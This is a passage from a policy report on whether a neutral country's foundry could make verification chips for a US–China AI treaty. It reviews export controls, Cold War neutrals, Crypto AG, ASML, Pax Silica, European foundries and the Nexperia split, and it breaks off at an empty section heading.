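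In July, legislators moved to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that negotiators had softened the ban on servicing restricted machines in China to a licence requirement.

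The MATCH Act was still not law on 8 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that day that Senator Ruben Gallego had said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

The proposed MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines in China, so it would not stop a third-country fab from making treaty chips. But it would strengthen the US claim to control Dutch and Japanese machines, and Congress could later extend that claim to other places. It would also make an exemption harder to get. The president and the agencies have usually set export controls, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that putting the machine controls into law would make those controls almost impossible to change.

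Under the Chip Security Act, one of the companion bills, the Commerce Department would have to make sellers of advanced AI chips track where exported chips are or keep checks on stocks of them. If it passed, Chinese officials might find it harder to accept a neutral security chip that reports location, because American law would already require a similar function for American purposes.

### What China can withhold

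Chinese controls would matter for the fab's supplies, and they would matter more for its deliveries to the United States than for its deliveries to China. China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and regulations from December 2024 give it a reach abroad similar to that of the American rules. The Ministry of Commerce can require a licence for certain foreign-made goods if they contain controlled Chinese materials or were made with controlled Chinese technology.

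Since August 2023, Chinese exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used mostly in specialised chips, optics and solar cells. In December 2024 China's commerce ministry banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States, and warned that it would hold companies in third countries responsible if they passed Chinese supplies on. It later suspended this ban, and the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027. The same notice also banned exports of dual-use items (goods with civilian and military uses) to American military users, and that ban is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

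An ordinary silicon chip on a mature node needs little or no gallium. Rare earths are a bigger concern because the factory's equipment contains them. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching chambers from the plasma, and strong magnets containing dysprosium or terbium drive precise motors. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, and since April 2025 it has required exporters to get a licence for each shipment of these three elements and four others. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the truce with Washington did not suspend this requirement.

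In October 2025 the ministry added five more rare earths to the list and, for the first time, applied the controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. A foreign-made magnet or sputtering target (the block of material from which a machine deposits a thin layer) would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold for China is 25%. The ministry also said it would review applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below. A mature-node fab would have avoided that extra scrutiny, but it would still have needed parts that the rule covered.

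China suspended these controls for a year after talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The extension covers six notices, including the provisions on foreign-made goods (Makhana Mornings, *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10*, 2026). The American suspension of the 50% rule ends on the same day, so each government can bring back its control if the other does.

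China can also punish a company for obeying American law. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign government's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. If the neutral fab refused to supply Huawei because BIS had denied a licence, Huawei might sue it in a Chinese court. The government could also freeze the fab's property in China or forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. A fab with no property in China could perhaps ignore the court, but a ban on dealing with it would still cut off its supply of Chinese materials. If the fab sent its chips to China for packaging, Beijing could stop them from leaving, as it did in 2025 with chips from the Dutch-based company Nexperia.

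The ministry keeps lists of foreign companies for this sort of pressure. In April 2025 it barred dual-use exports to 16 American entities, and it barred another 11 from trading with China or making new investments there. Both measures are on hold for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

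| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US foreign direct product rules and Entity List | In force |
| US 50% rule on affiliates | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on AI chips in third countries | In force since 19 November |
| MATCH Act | Before Congress |
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| Chinese ban on sending them to the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
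| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese controls of October 2025, including foreign-made goods | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | In force |

Neither country's current export controls would prevent a neutral fab from opening. American controls are the greater danger to it, because China can't yet replace all the American machines and software, while the fab uses such small quantities of rare earths that it could stockpile several years' worth. But China could also slow down the companies that make the fab's machines, and the fab would find it harder to protect those companies than itself.

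### The exemption both powers would have to grant

An American exemption would have to cover more than sales of the finished chip. The fab would need guaranteed access to machines, parts, software and visiting engineers, even if Chinese entities owned part of it. It would also need permission to deliver to Huawei and other listed Chinese companies. Admitting Chinese inspectors to the fab would require separate permission, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

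China would have to license materials for the fab and its toolmakers without reviewing each shipment. It would have to let the fab deliver to any American data centre that the agreement covered. Some of those centres work for the Pentagon, so China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military could block deliveries to them if Chinese export controls applied to a treaty chip or its materials. China would also have to promise not to punish the fab for withholding a delivery when the agreement required it.

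American export regulations already exempt some equipment because it is used to verify treaties. One licence exception lets exporters send many items to the International Atomic Energy Agency for official nuclear safeguards, and another part of the same exception covers inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. These provisions are a small precedent for exempting the equipment in a verification chip factory, though neither was written for a factory that runs for decades.

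BIS could grant or withdraw an exemption for treaty chips quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its rules without prior notice or public comment. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing permission to bring American tools into their fabs in China, but in August 2025 Washington announced that it would end the arrangement in about four months. It later gave them annual licences instead, so the fabs kept running but the companies had to reapply each year.

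A law would be safer than a regulation, and it might be necessary if the MATCH Act passed, because an agency cannot set aside a restriction that Congress has made mandatory. Congress could still repeal the law. Even a ratified treaty would not be secure, since American courts apply a later law over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. In China, the commerce ministry can withdraw a licence and the state can leave a treaty. China's Export Control Law also allows Beijing to retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests, which gives it a legal basis to respond if Washington acts first.

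Either power could therefore revoke its exemption. The agreement could require a year's notice, but a government might break that promise and accept the diplomatic consequences. The fab would then depend on the spare parts and materials it had in stock, and on whether its host country was willing to resist.

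## How have neutral states behaved when great powers pressed them?

A country that hosted the fab might have to refuse a demand from a government it depended on. The European neutrals faced such demands in the Cold War, when the United States wanted their help with its embargo on the Soviet bloc. Most of them secretly gave way. Governments have held out longer in other disputes, usually over goods they could make without the other side's help.

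### Joining the embargo without joining CoCom

Between November 1949 and January 1950, the United States and its European NATO allies set up CoCom, a committee that agreed on which strategic goods its members would not sell to communist countries. Sweden and Switzerland refused to join because they thought membership was incompatible with their neutrality. But both could make many of the goods that CoCom members had stopped selling, so communist countries could get around the embargo unless the two cooperated.

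Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *No room for neutrality?*, used government archives and CoCom's files to trace what the neutrals did. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop Western strategic goods from passing through to the Soviet Union. American officials also wanted limits on goods that Sweden made itself, and they restricted and delayed sales of strategic materials until Sweden agreed. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a Swedish official and later head of the United Nations, unofficially agreed with the American ambassador that Sweden would avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries where it could.

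Switzerland first offered to hold its strategic exports at about their 1949–50 level. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods. In July 1951 Swiss negotiators agreed to deeper cuts, in an oral agreement that let the government keep describing its policy as independent.

The Swedish government told companies to refuse orders for goods on CoCom's lists unless it had approved the sale, and to tell the customer that they lacked capacity or raw materials. The host of a treaty chip fab could do the same. Managers could blame a broken machine for late deliveries to one side, and that side would need access to the production records to check.

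Finland depended on Western supplies and bordered the Soviet Union. Finnish officials quietly helped to stop Western goods from being resold, but they refused to halt sales of Finnish-made tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. Western governments were careful with Finland because harsh treatment might have strengthened the Finnish communists and pushed the country towards Moscow. The dispute largely ended after CoCom dropped many of the disputed goods from its lists in 1954 and 1958.

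Each neutral state negotiated alone, and Jensen-Eriksen thinks this weakened them. Denmark, a CoCom member, could join other small members in blocking American proposals, and it kept a fairly independent trade policy. Sweden, which formally stayed outside CoCom, conceded more than Denmark did.

American pressure was only part of the reason neutral countries cooperated. Many of their officials and industrialists feared the Soviet Union and were glad to help. China would therefore have reason to look at a host's sympathies as well as its trade figures, since a government that privately preferred one side would need less pressure to help it.

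### Datasaab and Austria's trade law

The United States pressed Sweden again in the late 1970s and 1980s, mainly over electronics. The Swedish company Datasaab had sold the Soviet Union an air traffic control system with American components. American officials had approved a limited version, but restricted parts went to Moscow anyway. In November 1981 the Swedish business weekly *Veckans Affärer* reported that the Swedish government had also broken a technology pact with the United States, according to a translation later released by the CIA. In 1984 the Datasaab business, by then part of Ericsson, agreed to pay about $3 million in American penalties, a record for an export-control case at the time.

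An American agency had punished a Swedish company for a sale between two foreign countries. The company could hardly ignore the penalty, because Swedish electronics firms needed American components for almost everything they made. Swedish authorities also became more active, and in November 1983 customs officers seized American VAX computer equipment that smugglers were sending to the Soviet Union.

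Austria had cooperated with American export controls since 1948, seven years before it declared itself neutral. It still had a reputation as a gap in the embargo, which gave Rathkolb's *Austria – Sieve to the East* its title. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration warned that Austria might lose access to advanced American technology, and in the middle of the decade Austria amended its foreign trade law so that it could control the re-export of sensitive imports. Its neutrality was part of the constitution, but that did not guarantee a supply of American technology. The government also had a strong reason to settle because Austria's state-owned steelmaker had founded a new chip factory near Graz with an American company.

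### Crypto AG

The closest precedent for a compromised treaty chip is the Swiss cipher machine from Crypto AG, which governments bought to protect diplomatic and military messages. The company's Swedish owner, Boris Hagelin, had already cooperated with American intelligence, and in 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company from him. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, but the CIA stayed until 2018, when the company was broken up and sold.

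The company sold strong encryption machines to some customers and weak ones to others. The machines encrypted a message by combining it with a long stream of characters generated from a secret key. In the weak machines, the stream looked random but was easy enough to reconstruct that an agency that knew about the flaw could realistically read the messages. According to Swissinfo, the intercepts influenced events such as the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979.

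In 2020 the GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, investigated what the authorities had known about Crypto AG. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), says that in 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it weaken machines for export. Army signals specialists recommended examining a suspect machine but did not get one until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. They had found only that the circuit did not match its description in the manual.

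In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. When his story reached the press, the Swiss police questioned him and 20 others connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged manipulation. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money, but gave up in May 1995 without identifying the owners.

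The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. It then collected technical details so that it could also read messages encrypted on those machines, and later did so with American consent. Only a handful of its staff knew. In 2017 the head of Swiss intelligence refused to accept a briefing note on the subject, and no defence minister heard of the operation until August 2019.

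The GPDel concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found that the joint operation had been legal, and that Swiss law still allowed a foreign agency to use a Swiss company against other states if the agency worked with Swiss intelligence. Swiss scholars quoted by Swissinfo disagree about whether this broke neutrality. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann calls it a clear violation, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew.

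After the government discussed the affair in December 2019, the economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies. In June 2020 the cabinet also put off deciding on their individual export applications while prosecutors investigated. The GPDel found no legal grounds for suspending the licences and thought the ministry had mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Sweden, which relied on equipment from one of the successors, was annoyed enough to cancel a celebration of its diplomatic relations with Switzerland. A host government can therefore cut off customers because it is embarrassed, even without foreign pressure.

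A treaty chip would be harder to corrupt in this way. Crypto AG had hidden owners and secret designs, and many of its customers lacked the skill to check what they bought. Both powers would know who owned the fab and could inspect the chip's design and samples of the chips. But these safeguards would not stop the host's own intelligence service from helping one side. If the fab were in Switzerland, the host agreement would have to forbid the kind of operation that the GPDel found legal.

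Switzerland's neutrality was also one reason Crypto AG was worth buying. The GPDel points out that companies on Swiss soil benefit from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign agencies a reason to hide behind them. It advises the Swiss government not to buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because the authorities can properly check only equipment developed and made in Switzerland. American and Chinese officials could use the same argument to reject a Swiss treaty chip. The Soviet Union and China, the two governments whose messages the CIA most wanted to read, never became Crypto AG customers.

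### Switzerland after the invasion of Ukraine

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland did not adopt the European Union's sanctions and only stopped people from using Swiss territory to evade them. It followed the same policy at first after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 28 February, under pressure from its neighbours, the United States and its own public, the government adopted the EU sanctions. It didn't need a vote in parliament, because Swiss law lets the government adopt sanctions imposed by the country's main trading partners.

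Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states the following month. In August 2022 it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. A host country that gives way to one power may lose the other's trust just as quickly, and that trust is the reason for putting a treaty chip fab there.

The government was much more stubborn about weapons. Buyers of Swiss arms normally promise not to pass them on without permission, and Swiss law barred exports to countries fighting an international war. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine about 12,400 Swiss-made rounds for anti-aircraft guns. It also turned down a Danish request to transfer armoured vehicles, and in 2023 it blocked the sale of 96 old Leopard tanks.

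Germany responded by having the ammunition made at home. Switzerland kept its restrictions through more than three years of criticism from friendly governments. Ministers could say that the law left them no choice, whereas the law on sanctions had let them decide. Swiss arms makers worried about losing European customers for good, and in December 2025 parliament voted to relax the rules for 25 mostly Western countries, though opponents set out to force a referendum.

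### The Netherlands and ASML

The Netherlands is an American ally, but the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the newest chips need. No neutral state had a comparable monopoly in 1951. If control of an irreplaceable product protected small states from pressure, it should have protected the Dutch well.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. American officials looked for a way to block the sale, but the machine contained too little American technology for US export controls to apply under the de minimis rule, so they lobbied the Dutch instead. The licence expired in mid-2019 and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

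The United States then turned to the less advanced immersion machines. In January 2023, three months after it introduced its own broad chip controls, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to add restrictions, and the Dutch licence requirement took effect that September. At the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for machines that ASML was about to deliver. In September 2024, it took over the licensing of two older models, which the United States had been controlling directly. The United States largely got what it wanted, though the Dutch government formally made the decisions.

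Dutch ministers did keep part of the trade with China. ASML went on selling older machines there, and China provided more than a third of its sales in 2024. The MATCH Act is an attempt to end much of this trade. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains from a weak position because it has no coherent semiconductor policy. The Dutch monopoly on EUV machines also depends on a light source from the United States.

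### Pressure from Beijing

China usually presses smaller states by restricting trade. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, Beijing froze political contacts with Norway, and Norwegian salmon lost much of its Chinese market. The Norwegian government does not choose the winner, so it had no decision of its own to reverse. In 2016 it promised in a joint statement with China not to support actions that undermined China's core interests.

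Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021. China stopped clearing most Lithuanian goods through customs and pressed multinational companies to drop Lithuanian suppliers. Lithuania kept the office's name for years. It sold little to China directly, and the EU took up its case at the World Trade Organization. By September 2026, Lithuania's foreign minister was planning for the country to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

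### Pax Silica

Pax Silica now includes several countries that might otherwise host a neutral fab. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* reported that the Netherlands attended the founding meeting without signing. The Netherlands joined on 23 June 2026 along with Germany, Greece and the EU, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026).

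Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* names most of the members as of late June. Besides those already mentioned, they were:

- Finland, Norway and Sweden
- India, Kazakhstan and the Philippines
- Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama

Taiwan supports the principles through a separate statement, and Austria is connected to them through the EU's signature. Switzerland is not among the countries Startmag names. Finland and Sweden, two of CoCom's reluctant partners, have also joined NATO since 2023.

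The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the group's founding text, requires little of its members and does not mention China or ban any sale. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and they say cooperation is important in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technology. A government could sign the declaration and still allow a fab to supply Chinese data centres.

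Ten members went further in San Francisco on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they adopted a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and called for stronger enforcement of the national rules that protect them. They describe themselves as "aligned partners" and propose five working groups, one on security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how members will carry this out. It also found no evidence of how much of a planned $250 million American fund had been spent.

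For a treaty chip, the working groups could matter more than the wording. CoCom influenced Sweden and Switzerland through informal contacts between officials, and regular meetings on technology security would create similar contacts. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask any of the ten whether it could refuse an American request to hold back deliveries.

### When refusal worked

| State and dispute | Main leverage | Outcome |
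|---|---|---|
| Sweden, its own strategic exports, 1950–51 | Delayed American supplies | Gave way in about eight months |
| Finland, tankers and copper, 1950s | American supplies, used cautiously | Held out until CoCom shortened its lists |
| Netherlands, EUV machines, 2018–19 | American lobbying of an ally | Gave way in about a year |
| Norway, Nobel prize, 2010–16 | Lost Chinese trade and contacts | Made a political concession after six years |
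| Lithuania, Taiwanese office, from 2021 | Blocked trade | Kept the name for years, with EU support |
| Switzerland, EU sanctions, 2022 | Pressure from its main trading partners | Gave way in four days |
| Switzerland, arms re-exports, 2022–25 | Threatened loss of customers | Refused for more than three years |

A long tradition of neutrality seems to have made little difference. Switzerland had the longest tradition of any of these states, yet it conceded in the same summer as Sweden. Its tradition also doesn't seem to explain why it gave up one policy within days in 2022 but defended another for years.

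The product and the leverage explain more, and they are connected because a product that needs foreign inputs gives the supplying country leverage. Finland could build a tanker and Switzerland could make ammunition without permission from the government that objected. Sweden's industry needed American materials, and Datasaab's system needed American parts. Withholding those inputs caused immediate harm, whereas the harm from losing a customer or from cold diplomatic relations came slowly. A chip fab would be in Sweden's position rather than Finland's because of its lasting dependence on foreign suppliers.

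Small states did better when others resisted with them. In June 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all backed their companies, and the French government ordered one American-owned firm to deliver. Together they defeated the restrictions, which President Reagan lifted in November. The four were large allies rather than neutrals, but the dispute was over the same kind of extraterritorial control that would threaten a treaty chip fab.

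In nearly all these cases, a great power wanted a small state to take its side against a rival. With a treaty chip fab, both powers would start by asking the host to supply them equally. If one later demanded that the host cut off the other, it would be breaking a promise the other had relied on, and the host could publish the demand and refuse it, citing the agreement. That protection would last only as long as both powers wanted the agreement. If one no longer wanted it, the host would be in roughly the position Sweden was in in 1950, so the fab should keep enough spare parts and finished chips to withstand well over eight months of pressure.

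## Could a European foundry make the chips?

European foundries could make a treaty chip without anyone building a new factory. The largest are in Dresden, Germany, where the US-based GlobalFoundries makes up to 950,000 wafers a year and a Taiwanese-led company is building another fab. Chinese officials would object that Germany belongs to NATO and that the US government could do serious harm to both companies' businesses. They could also point to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker whose management the Dutch government overrode in 2025.

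### Who takes outside designs

Some of Europe's biggest chip companies make almost only their own products. To make the verification chips, they would have to open their production lines to a foreign design and to inspectors from both powers, whereas a foundry already makes chips for outside customers. The process ranges below are approximate.

| Company and site | Process | Main owners | Outside designs | Status |
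|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden | 55 to 22 nm | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund | Yes | Running and expanding |
| ESMC, Dresden | 28 to 12 nm | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | Yes | Under construction, first output planned for 2027 |
| X-FAB, Germany and France | 1,000 to 110 nm | Xtrion, a Belgian holding company, and others | Yes | Running and expanding |
| STMicroelectronics, Crolles (France) | Down to 28 nm, with 18 nm to follow | French and Italian states 27.5%; other shareholders | Mostly its own | Running |
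| STMicroelectronics, Agrate and Catania (Italy) | Older nodes and power chips | As above | Mostly its own | Running and expanding |
| Infineon, Dresden and Villach (Austria) | Mainly power chips | Public shareholders | Its own | Running |
| ams OSRAM, Premstätten (Austria) | 350 and 180 nm | Public shareholders | Some | Running |
| EM Microelectronic, Marin (Switzerland) | Older nodes | Swatch Group | Mostly its own | Running |

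Making the treaty chips would take up very little of GlobalFoundries' capacity in Dresden. The plant should be able to make more than one million wafers a year by the end of 2028, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries tops out Dresden expansion* (2026). About 2,700 chips measuring 5 by 5 millimetres fit on one wafer. If 90% of them worked, a million chips would take about 410 wafers, or less than four hours of production at that rate. Germany's federal cybersecurity office has also certified the plant for making security chips.

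ESMC will run newer processes than a treaty chip needs. Germany is supporting it with €5 billion, which the European Commission approved under EU rules (*Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*, 2024). According to EU Reporter, any customer will be able to place orders, not just the four shareholders. X-FAB's much older processes might suit a small chip that only stores a key and signs records, but it would be difficult to use them for a guarantee processor, which has to inspect all of an AI chip's traffic.

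STMicroelectronics comes closest among the companies that make their own products. It runs a 28 nm process at Crolles and has long designed chips for bank cards and passports. Infineon has similar design experience, but its Dresden and Villach fabs specialise in power chips, which switch large currents and need different processes from logic chips.

Europe also has public research lines, which could make prototypes or help to check another fab's work:

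- IHP, in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, runs a 130 nm process and makes small batches for outside users. It has published the design rules and cell library for one version, so anyone could look for cells that an attacker might swap unnoticed.
- CEA-Leti, in Grenoble, develops processes similar to those at Crolles and Dresden. It belongs to the French atomic energy commission, which also designs France's nuclear warheads.
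- imec, in Leuven, Belgium, works on the newest processes with companies from around the world. In 2015 it joined Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC in a venture to develop 14 nm production. In November 2026 the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips reported that it was joining Belgian Defence in developing military technology.

None of the three is set up to deliver hundreds of thousands of identical chips a year for decades.

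### Ties to Washington and Beijing

| Company | Ties to Washington | Ties to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Headquarters in New York State; award of up to $1.5 billion in subsidies; makes chips for the Pentagon | Abandoned a fab in Chengdu; has since engaged a Chinese foundry to serve customers there |
| ESMC, through TSMC | Award of up to $6.6 billion for fabs in Arizona | TSMC has fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai |
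| STMicroelectronics | Large American customers | Joint venture in Chongqing; a Chinese foundry makes some of its microcontrollers |
| Infineon | Large American customers; sold its Texas fab in 2025 | Plant in Wuxi; China is its largest market |
| X-FAB | Fab in Texas, with a preliminary subsidy offer of up to $50 million | Sells to Chinese customers |

Washington could put pressure on GlobalFoundries without a new export rule, because the company has Pentagon contracts to protect. In 2024 BIS fined it $500,000 for shipping chips without a licence to a Chinese company on the Entity List, even though the mistake was small and GlobalFoundries reported it voluntarily. After that fine, its managers would probably be cautious about any order from China.

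GlobalFoundries is expanding its Dresden plant partly for military customers. Germany is contributing €495 million, and eeNews Europe's *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m state aid* reports that the company will adapt its processes for aerospace, defence and critical infrastructure, with all manufacturing in Europe. China might welcome a production route that kept the treaty chip's files out of the United States. But the operator of a plant with secret defence work would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors walk around it.

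ESMC's difficulty is its connection to Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory, and a war there could cut the Dresden fab off from the engineers who know its processes best. TSMC also has a history of following American orders. It stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and in June 2025 Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list.

STMicroelectronics has the most balanced ties of the companies in the table. But its two largest shareholders are NATO governments, and they could disagree with each other about a Chinese order.

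### What a European government could do to the fab

Investment screening lets a government review a foreign purchase and block it or attach conditions. It would matter most if Chinese investors owned part of the fab. In November 2022 Germany stopped a Chinese-owned Swedish company from buying the chipmaker Elmos's fab in Dortmund. That same month Britain ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab in Wales, more than a year after Nexperia had taken full control. American companies later bought both plants.

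EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to require every member state to screen foreign investment in sensitive technologies, including semiconductors. A government that approved a shared fab could set conditions on who sat on the board or saw technical data. Even if those conditions didn't affect production, they might leave the Chinese owner with a share of the profits but little say in how the fab was run.

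Export licensing would affect the finished chips. The EU's dual-use regulation covers many encryption products, and national authorities decide whether to license their export. These authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted product if it might have a military use in a country under an arms embargo, and EU leaders have maintained an embargo against China since 1989. A member state can add its own controls for public security. A German official could therefore delay deliveries to China by processing a licence application slowly.

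The European Chips Act of 2023 also lets the European Commission order certain subsidised fabs to put urgent orders first during a declared shortage, even if that means breaking other contracts. GlobalFoundries and ESMC have accepted this condition. Treaty chips would take up so little capacity that a shortage should not crowd them out, but the agreement should still exempt them.

These powers leave a government short of running the company itself. For that, the Dutch used an emergency law.

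### How Nexperia came apart

Each year Nexperia makes more than 110 billion simple chips such as transistors and diodes. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020, for over 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's headquarters are in Nijmegen and its biggest factory is in Hamburg, but it sent much of its European output to China for packaging.

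By late 2023 Nexperia's Chinese ownership was causing trouble with Western governments, and its managers asked the Dutch economics ministry to help the company win recognition as Dutch. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, resisted the changes needed for this recognition.

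BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 12 June 2025 American officials told their Dutch counterparts, "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced," according to minutes in a court ruling described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). According to the ruling, Zhang dismissed Dutch managers and told Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, when it needed only about a third of that amount.

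On 29 September BIS issued the 50% rule. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule combined the holdings of several listed owners and included indirect holdings. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so the rule covered Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of the business or dismiss executives without his permission. He could also block or reverse decisions he thought would harm the company or Europe's supply. Ordinary production could continue. In early October the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put nearly all the voting rights under an independent administrator.

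The Dutch government said it acted because Nexperia was badly managed. In its statement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), it cited a threat to technical knowledge and production in Europe and denied that the order was directed at any other country. Karremans told parliament that no foreign government had pressed him. American policy probably played some part, given the June meeting and the date of the order. But the judges found conflicts of interest at Nexperia, so the Dutch could have had good reasons of their own.

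#### China's export stop

On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips and parts, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Carmakers ran short within weeks because they use these cheap chips for ordinary functions such as windows and wipers. Bloomberg News' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025) reported that Honda halved output at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican plant on 28 October. Toyota felt little effect.

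The parts maker Bosch had to cut working hours or put staff on leave at three European plants. Chiang's *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers* reports that this affected about 2,500 of the 3,300 workers at Braga in Portugal. None of these companies was a party to the dispute.

Washington and Beijing then made the deal that eased the shortage. On 30 October China announced that the United States would suspend the 50% rule for a year. DW cites a Wall Street Journal report that China agreed to allow some Nexperia chip exports after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China lifted its limits on civilian exports on 9 November, and Karremans suspended his order ten days later. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill.

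The order had lasted 50 days. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, welcomed the suspension but wanted the order withdrawn completely. It blamed the Dutch side for the whole disruption and accused the economics ministry of pushing for an "erroneous ruling" in the Enterprise Chamber.

#### Two companies under one name

The court's measures stayed in force, and by then Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese business had begun to split. In late October headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants and said the plants had not paid. Nexperia China denied breaking any contract and said headquarters owed it 1 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia Denies Reports of Chinese CEO's Reinstatement* (2025).

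In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. According to its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its voting majority, and the minister's order played no role in the decision. This is the Dutch answer to Beijing's complaint, but a Chinese investor may see little difference between losing control of a company through a minister's order and losing it through a court's.

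The division deepened in March, when Nexperia disabled the office accounts of its employees in China. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry cautions Nexperia over actions threatening chip supply chain* (2026) reported the ministry's warning that the Dutch would be responsible for any new supply crisis. By late August Nexperia China had found local wafer suppliers, and its chief executive said it was close to producing everything within China. The rest of Nexperia was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

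In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan, the southern Chinese city where Nexperia has its main packaging plant. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, it claimed 8 billion yuan and the return of control of Nexperia. Wingtech argues that the defendants unlawfully carried out Dutch "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia (2026) answered that it had gone to court in Amsterdam only to stop severe mismanagement.

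In August the Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million). The assets included Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, and the freeze runs until August 2029, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia said its daily operations would continue as normal.

#### The rulings of November 2026

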